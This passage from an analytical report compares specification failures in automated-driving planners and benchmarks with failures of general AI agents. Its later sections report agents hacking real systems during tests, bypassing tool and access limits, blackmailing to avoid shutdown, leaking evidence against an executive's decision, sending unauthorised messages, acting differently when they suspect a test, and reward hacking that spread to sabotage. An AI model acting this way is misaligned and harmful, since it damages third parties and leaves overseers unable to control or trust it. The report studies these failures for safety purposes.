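| Self-play policy | 60 | 51 |
| PDM-Closed with the self-play policy as a fallback | 68 | 57 |

PDM-Closed did well in routine scenes but couldn't change lanes or negotiate with other drivers. The self-play policy completed more of the interactive scenes by driving assertively. When other cars replayed real human movements, self-play scored 39 in the interactive scenes, imitation scored 38, and PDM-Closed scored 21.

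Some planners handle unfamiliar cities better than others. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) took planners developed on nuPlan's American and Singaporean data and tested them in 1,182 scenes that drones had recorded in four German cities and San Francisco. These scenes contained far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's. Imitation planners lost up to 76% of their score. The rule-based planner made less progress but had the fewest collisions, and CaRL, a policy trained on rewards, held up best overall. Disturbances to steering and acceleration cut CaRL's score by at most 8%.

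In these comparisons, the rule-based planner received exact positions and a detailed map. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) instead used the imperfect perception of UniAD, an end-to-end model with its own learned planner, and replaced only that planner with each of 16 textbook designs. The tests used HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that generates camera images from reconstructions of real drives and inserts extra cars.

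Nine of the 16 textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's planner, and the other seven scored lower. The best scored 41.8, compared with 32.0 for UniAD's planner, and a closely related design reached 41.0, so the result doesn't depend on one particular design. The gain was greatest with stationary cars, which UniAD's planner hit in 31 of 80 scenes and the best textbook planner hit in 13. There was no gain when another car steered towards the test car, because both planners used forecasts that didn't include the turn, an error that better rules can't correct.

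This experiment also helps separate specification failures from other kinds. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the best textbook planner completed the route with the same perception and forecasts. The information needed to avoid those 31 crashes was therefore available, which makes them strong examples of specification failure in a learned planner. In another 131 of the 182 runs, both planners hit a car, so the cause is unclear.

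Newer learned models do better than UniAD, which dates from 2023. WA-JEPA scored 44.9 on the same scenes, ahead of every textbook planner. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to policies that drive from camera images and adapts them to real images. Look lists a HUGSIM score of 40.0 for its model, though on a different set of scenes.

### Tests of traffic law

A planner can avoid collisions and still break the law, so *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich et al., 2026) tests compliance directly. It places 34 road signs on real street layouts from Moscow and automatically checks whether planners obey them. In some tests, the shortest route goes down a prohibited road, but a longer route is legal. Because a car that never moves breaks few rules, a planner passes only if it both obeys the sign and reaches its destination.

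The eight standard planners were IDM, four variants of it and three learned policies. They passed between 2.9% and 9.0% of the time, and the hand-written planners did no better than the learned ones when nobody had written the relevant rules. None of the eight had explicit access to the traffic rules, so these results don't show that they understood the signs and ignored them.

The researchers then made law-abiding versions of all eight planners by adding hard constraints near signs, and used the best of their drives as training examples. They added the signs to the inputs of one learned planner, PlanT-2, and trained it on these examples, after which its pass rate rose from 5.9% to 72.3%. This shows that a learned policy can acquire many rules once engineers specify them. But the test used the same signs as the training, on different streets, and left out signs that apply only to certain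 vehicles or at certain times, as many school-zone limits do.

Driving is harder when several traffic rules apply at once. *DriveCombo* (2026) reports that UniAD's driving score fell from 45.81 to 27.59 on 15 short routes designed to test combinations of traffic rules. The score measures more than legal compliance, so heavier traffic or more difficult manoeuvres may partly explain the drop.

*ExceptionDrive* (2026) added hazards to recorded scenes and tested seven planners, including several that combine vision and language. ST-P3, an older model without a language component, did best, but it responded appropriately to only 21% of the hazards. Impromptu VLA, a vision-language planner, changed its path the most when a hazard appeared, but the change was often unsafe. The test doesn't show whether a planner failed to recognise the hazard or recognised it and chose badly. All seven also received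 the same driving history with and without the hazard, so a planner that relied on its past motion might have continued as before.

### What a rule layer catches and blocks

Many developers now combine the two approaches. PlusAI (2026), which develops automated lorries, describes a layer similar to Waymo's that screens several candidate paths with collision checks and other basic constraints. PlusAI gives no figures for how often this layer intervenes.

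Benchmarks give some idea of the benefit. The table uses scores that Look compiled from nuPlan tests with responsive traffic. Test14-hard puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage because researchers chose scenes in which that planner did badly.

| Planner | Val14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's best textbook planner (rules) | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| CaRL (learned from rewards) | 90.6 | Not reported |
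| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with rule-based refinement | 92.9 | 82.0 |

Learned planners have advanced since 2023, when the best one scored 72 on Val14. Refining Diffusion Planner's plans with rules still adds 10 to 13 points, and the combination has the highest score in both columns.

The gain has a drawback, which the hybrid planner of Distelzweig and colleagues illustrates. The planner uses PDM-Closed whenever at least one of the 15 rule-based paths is acceptable, and otherwise switches to the self-play policy. The researchers tested it on interPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenes.

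| Measure (out of 100) | Self-play policy alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 90 | 97.5 |
| Keeping to the correct direction | 61 | 96 |
| Comfort | 11 | 89 |
| Progress along the route | 70 | 44 |

The rules prevented many wrong-way manoeuvres and some collisions, but progress fell by more than a third. Some of the lost progress had come from driving on the wrong side of the road, which people would not want. The rest may include progress from safe manoeuvres that the rules didn't allow. PDM-Closed considers only paths within a metre of the lane's centre, so it can't get past an obstacle that fills the lane. The self-play fallback exists for such cases, but it takes over only when every rule-based path has failed.

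To measure how often rules wrongly block a plan, researchers would need to count the safe plans that the rules rejected. Benchmark scores don't include that count, and a low progress score can come from a justified stop, an unnecessary stop or a poor choice of route.

### Benchmark scores as hand-written objectives

Like a planner's cost function, a benchmark score is a formula that engineers wrote, and it can omit or misrank objectives. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that nuPlan's score rewards progress and penalises hard braking but doesn't count red-light violations. A planner can therefore gain points by running a red light. In CARLA, another of their three benchmarks, the penalty for running a red light is nearly as large as the penalty for hitting another vehicle. The test scenes of Distelzweig and colleagues don't include traffic lights or stop signs.

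Such choices can change which planner comes out ahead. The planner that did best on HUGSIM in Look scored 84.0 on Val14 in responsive traffic, behind the textbook design's 90.4. Planners that search for their own path tend to cut corners through the oncoming lane, which nuPlan penalises and HUGSIM doesn't. This difference in scoring may explain part of the reversal.

Even a collision count depends on how the designers define a collision. In Look's open-loop tests, using the car's true outline, a textbook planner had a collision rate of 0.14% and UniAD's planner had a rate of 0.53%. With a coarser outline, the textbook planner's rate was 0.75% and UniAD's was 0.28%. Most of the textbook planner's extra collisions came from two scenes in which the car was standing still and the coarse method put its outline in the wrong place.

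Canevaro and colleagues had to relax nuPlan's limits for the crowded German streets. They counted a violation only when a car strayed more than 3 metres beyond the drivable area, instead of 0.3 metres. This may be sensible where people drive through shared spaces and car parks, but the same manoeuvre can then pass in one test and fail in another.

Planners with different priorities can also receive nearly the same overall score. *WorkIng* (2026) found that two end-to-end planners had driving scores only 0.02 apart in simulated roadworks, although one drove more aggressively and the other committed proportionally fewer infractions. Someone deciding which planner to allow near a road crew would want to see those results separately.

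Benchmarks can also reward imitation indirectly. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) warns that some closed-loop scores include points for matching the recorded driver, which reintroduces the bias of open-loop tests. If the recorded driver rolled through a stop sign, a planner that stopped fully could lose points. If neither the planner's engineers nor the benchmark's designers thought of school buses, a planner would lose no points for driving past them.

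## Which lessons apply to general AI agents

A general AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, such as a web browser or a command line, often for many steps without further instructions. Its developers, like people who write planners and benchmarks, can't list everything that people want. Between July and October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published four accounts of agents that took unwanted actions on other people's computers. These accounts and a few experiments show which patterns from the driving records recur in a very different kind of system.

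### The shared problem of incomplete objectives

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five research problems about accidents in machine learning. Two of them, side effects and reward hacking, start from a wrong objective function. A side effect is damage to something the objective leaves out, such as a vase that a cleaning robot knocks over because going round it would take longer, or a pedestrian soaked by a passing car. Reward hacking means scoring well through a loophole, as the simulated car in Tartu did when it drove round the end of a stop line.

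*Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) quotes a warning that an objective covering only one part of the environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment", and argues that such problems are new forms of old objections to utilitarianism. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete objective does more and more harm, because the things it omits compete with the rest for the same resources. For example, a planner rewarded for speed but not for giving cyclists room will use up the last half metre of a cyclist's clearance if that makes the trip slightly faster.

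### Old rules and new components

Waymo's rule about keeping out of a bus's way did little harm until a new prediction method made it conflict with waiting for children. Agents have failed in a similar way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

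The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the prompts did not limit where the models could look. This omission was harmless on an isolated network, because there was nothing else to find. Once the network was connected, leaving other people's systems alone became an unspecified objective.

Anthropic's training had a similar gap. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. The great majority of the relevant safety training consisted of conversations without tools. That was enough while people mainly chatted with the models, but it didn't cover models that could send emails and act on their own. The researchers think this gap was largely responsible for the blackmail, rather than a reward that encouraged it. Better safety data reduced the behaviour, and the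 reduction lasted through further reinforcement learning.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models given identical final-stage training adopted different values, depending on which documents they had learned from earlier.

This lesson applies well to agents and may matter even more for them, since a developer can give an agent a new tool or permission without changing the model, and every earlier test was then run on a different system. But the faulty connection only partly explains the break-ins. Anthropic also found that Claude "tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence" that it was on the real internet.

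### Repairs that miss related cases

Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after software updates, and the public record doesn't show whether the repairs were too narrow. Kutasov and colleagues could test whether repairs to agents were too narrow because they trained several versions of the same model. They measured how often each version took a harmful option in fictional scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

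| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the assistant also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

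The second row most resembles patching a single case. Every example showed an assistant turning down an opportunity much like those in the test, yet the rate of harmful choices fell by only a third. Adding reasons to the examples lowered it much further. However, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, even when the test score was almost perfect. The advice data looked least like the test and gave the best overall result in an audit.

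Anthropic had trained only two released models on scenarios of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Haiku 4.5 later sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. One incident can't show that narrow training was to blame, but a good score on blackmail tests did not predict how the model would behave on a police website.

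Anthropic has since published case studies of other failures, including agents that altered records or hid a code change. It presents them as a follow-up to the blackmail research, in which it had reported substantial progress. According to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), the company also acknowledged in October that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and using a computer.

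The evidence for this lesson is stronger for agents than for cars, because the experiments changed one thing at a time. The experiments also suggest a possible remedy, which is to train a language model on the reasons for actions as well as the actions themselves. Recordings of human driving don't include the driver's reasons. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they worked mainly with small and mid-sized models, that their tests cover a limited set of failures, and that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

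### When an agent should stop

The Cruise car dragged a woman while pulling over to what its designers considered a safer place to stop, and Waymo's stalled cars held up an ambulance. The agents in Anthropic's accounts, by contrast, mostly carried on when they should have stopped.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the actions into four categories: submitting sensitive forms on real websites, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting round a limit on one of Claude's own tools, and getting round a restriction on data that required a fee or an access token. In such cases, Claude could have stopped and told the user that the task was impossible within the rules. This would usually have caused the user very little trouble, whereas a car that stops can block a junction. Anthropic judged that the cases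 had minimal effect on the outside world.

The earlier break-ins were more serious. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* contrasts three models in similar situations. One stopped by itself, another kept treating the real world as a simulation, and an older one continued after recognising that its target might be real. According to Fortune (2026), the model that stopped had scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application before it concluded that the system was not part of the exercise.

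Even for an agent, stopping doesn't always make things safe. In another of these incidents, Claude published a malicious software package that reached 15 real systems in about an hour. Stopping immediately after publishing would have left the package available, so a safe ending also required someone to withdraw it and warn the people affected. Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's appointments to a new system and deleting the old entries as it goes. If it stops halfway, neither system has the full list. Agents doing such work need something like a minimal risk condition, and the right one depends on the task.

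The lesson transfers only in part, however, because none of the harm in these accounts came from stopping. For the web tasks and security tests that Anthropic describes, "stop and report" would have been a good default. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor Anthropic has built along these lines, which detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. The alert matters because none of the affected organisations had noticed the break-ins before Anthropic contacted them.

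### What a human approver can miss

In Austin, a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals, and the car drove past. Many AI agents similarly rely on human approval. Willison (2025), a software developer, discussed a version of Claude that asks users before publishing, making purchases or sharing personal data. He doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about the security risks. He was making an argument and did not document a mistaken approval, but the Austin worker gave a wrong answer even though answering such questions was their job.

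Approval also depends on the agent asking for it. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had sometimes sent emails without permission, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*.

An agent may also consult a person and then disregard the answer. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which a model playing an assistant called Atlas took evidence of a problem to a fictional chief executive, who decided to proceed anyway. Atlas wrote, "I respect that the call is yours to make". It then tried to alert outside researchers, and when that failed, it helped a junior employee leak the evidence. Some people would think the leak justified, but a company could not have relied on the chief executive's decision to control the agent.

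Another danger is that an agent can influence the people around it, including this employee. In Anthropic's case studies, some models steered or coached a human coworker. A Waymo car sends a remote worker a short question about the scene, whereas an agent writes its own request and chooses what to mention. It can therefore make a dangerous action look routine without stating anything false.

People also can't review everything. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million for review. One person spending a minute on each would need about 77 working years. Anthropic used Claude instead. That was probably the only practical choice, but a reviewer built from a similar model may share the blind spots of the model under review.

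The driving lesson therefore applies to agents but is too narrow. The human may give a wrong answer, but may also never receive the agent's request, receive a slanted one, or give an answer that the agent ignores.

### Low failure rates and serious breaches

Waymo's cars were illegally passing school buses in the same autumn that they had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Anthropic's first review of its security tests covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had reached real systems. Each of the six involved access to somebody else's computers without permission. One in about 23,500 would be an excellent error rate for most software, but success in the other runs did not help the organisations affected.

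The figure is also a poor estimate of how often an agent will break the rule. BTW Media warns that the figure describes the scope of a review, and that the runs differed in model, date and configuration. In many runs, the model may never have had a working connection or a reason to look beyond the test. The first search also missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident.

The figure was very different in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The institute had deliberately left internet access on and had not told the models to avoid it, and the usual safeguards were off. These conditions made a breach much more likely, so the result is weak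 evidence about ordinary use. But it does show that the larger total can hide a high rate under particular conditions. As with the school buses, the useful measure is breaches per opportunity, but an agent's opportunities are much harder to count than a car's encounters with buses.

Small percentages can also add up to many events. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of one of Anthropic's safety documents, reports that a model got round a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. At a million outputs a day (an invented figure), that could mean nearly 100 cases a day.

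An average over all of an agent's tasks is the wrong measure for a rule that people want it never to break, such as staying out of other people's systems. Of the lessons from automated cars, this one applies most completely to general AI agents, because it depends only on arithmetic.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

An automated car can steer, accelerate and brake. It can harm only what is near it, and its brakes and tyres limit what it can do in a second, so engineers can check each planned path against a fairly short list of physical constraints. An agent with a command line can write new software, contact strangers or scan 9,000 computers, and nobody has a comparable list for everything it might type.

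Cars also have an operational design domain, which Waymo could narrow when floods made fast roads dangerous. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the tools and permissions it receives. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security firm NyxLab, told PBS that safety is increasingly about which authorities agents have and "which actions require approval". Permissions are a weaker boundary than a map, because one general tool can allow a very wide range of actions. The break-ins also happened outside the intended domain without Anthropic or its testing partner knowing, whereas everyone nearby can see a robotaxi in a closed freeway lane.

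Engineers of automated cars can start from traffic law, which is detailed and public, though hard to formalise. Laws apply to general AI agents too, including those against unauthorised access to computers, but no equivalent of the highway code covers when an agent should give up on a task. Anthropic wrote its own statement of how Claude should behave, called a constitution, and is also the main judge of whether Claude follows it.

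The most important difference is that an agent may reason about whether it is being tested. In its 2025 study of blackmail, Anthropic found that a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested and more when it stated that the situation was real. Willison noted from the safety documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5 that the company decided not to publish full results from these tests because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. No recall, investigation or crash report about robotaxis or Tesla's software suggests that a car detected that it was being tested and drove differently.

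In the hacking incidents, believing they were being tested seems to have made the models less cautious, since a model that thinks everything around it is simulated has little reason to hold back. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the UK institute was not yet sure when its agent had understood that its actions were real. So a model's belief that it is being tested can make it look safer than it is, or lead it to do real damage.

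This also makes failures harder to classify. Mistaking a real company for a simulated one resembles a perception failure. Anthropic also found recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task, which is a specification failure. But if a model discounts evidence because accepting it would end the task, its objective is distorting what it perceives. In a car with separate modules, the planner's objective of making progress can't affect whether the perception module detects a red light. A single network that handles both perception and action offers less assurance that its objective won't affect what it perceives.

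A fault learned in one kind of task can also spread to others. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do either. A driving network may also learn several faults together, but it cannot deceive the engineers who investigate it.

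### How far Cummings and Koopman take the analogy

In *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, a 2023 IEEE Spectrum article, former NHTSA adviser Missy Cummings drew broad lessons about AI. She argued that automation replaces drivers' mistakes with programmers' mistakes, that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict, and that systems need maintenance as the world changes. She also warned about effects on the wider system, such as stalled cars that block emergency crews. These points have held up well, and Anthropic's unnoticed network connection is a good example of her point about programmers' mistakes.

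Her remaining argument was that language models and driving networks both make statistical guesses and lack judgement when they are uncertain. This fits the agents of 2026 less well. The model that stopped after 9,000 scans did so because it had worked out that one of the systems wasn't part of the exercise. It realised this too late, but a system that could only repeat familiar patterns would probably never have realised it. For an agent like this, the more pressing problem is whether it acts on what it has understood.

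*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), by Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen, proposes that a safe system must have a low average risk and also satisfy a set of constraints, such as not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. This definition extends readily to AI agents that do thousands of tasks well but break into a stranger's server during one. However, Koopman's work deals mainly with machines in the physical world, and his demand that automated cars behave like careful drivers relies on a long legal tradition about what careful drivers do. Courts have had much less time to decide what a careful AI agent would do.

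Two objections to comparing AI agents with automated cars weaken any attempt to predict from the history of robotaxis how often agents will fail or how quickly they will improve. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised both in an October 2025 interview with Andrej Karpathy, who formerly led AI at Tesla. Patel said that a crash can kill someone while most software mistakes do little harm, and that language models begin with general knowledge that early self-driving systems lacked. Karpathy replied that a mistake in important software can expose the personal data of millions of people. The hacking incidents support his reply, since the agents caused real intrusions without touching anything physical.

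### What developers have to report

Much of what the public knows about robotaxis comes from mandatory crash reports and recall notices. The reporting rules for general AI are newer and make less of the record public.

| System | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash reports for automated cars | A crash above set thresholds | Five days, or the 15th of the next month | Most fields, though companies can claim confidentiality for the narrative |
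| US recall notices | A safety defect, even without a crash | Five working days after the company decides that one exists | The notice, including the defect and the remedy |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general models | A serious incident, such as a death or major damage to property | Without undue delay | No general right to read the report |
| California's SB 53, for frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymous yearly summaries, starting in 2027 |
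| Voluntary incident databases | A news report or submission | None | The whole entry |

The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models adds deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. SB 53 covers injuries or deaths from a loss of control over a model or from stolen model weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if no one is injured, as long as the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside tests designed to provoke it.

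On the published facts, the false homicide tip would probably not meet either law's definition. According to a White House statement quoted by IANS, Anthropic discovered the government website incidents in late September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that the company told the Philadelphia police on 7 October. A company that learned of a minor robotaxi crash in late September would have had until 15 October to report it, so Anthropic was not slow by that standard. But Anthropic seems to have had no fixed deadline, and a company that kept such an incident quiet might not have broken either law.

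Neither law requires a close equivalent of Waymo's recall notice about school buses, which publicly described a defect that had hurt nobody. Anthropic's reports partly fill this gap. In places they are more informative than Waymo's filings, because they describe the model's reasoning and how the company searched for further cases. Anthropic also arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to examine the hacking incidents. But Anthropic decided what to publish, and it withheld names and details, partly to protect organisations whose systems were still vulnerable. Its competitors don't legally have to publish similar reports.

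Voluntary databases can collect cases from many companies, but they depend on what others have already made public, and their entries can be incomplete. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has an entry on Waymo's freeway recall titled *Waymo Recalls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis Over AI Navigation Flaw in U.S*. Its AI-written text attributes the recall to cars that failed to recognise and avoid construction zones, but omits the other cause Waymo had given, that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A researcher who used the entry to count specification failures would probably miss this one.
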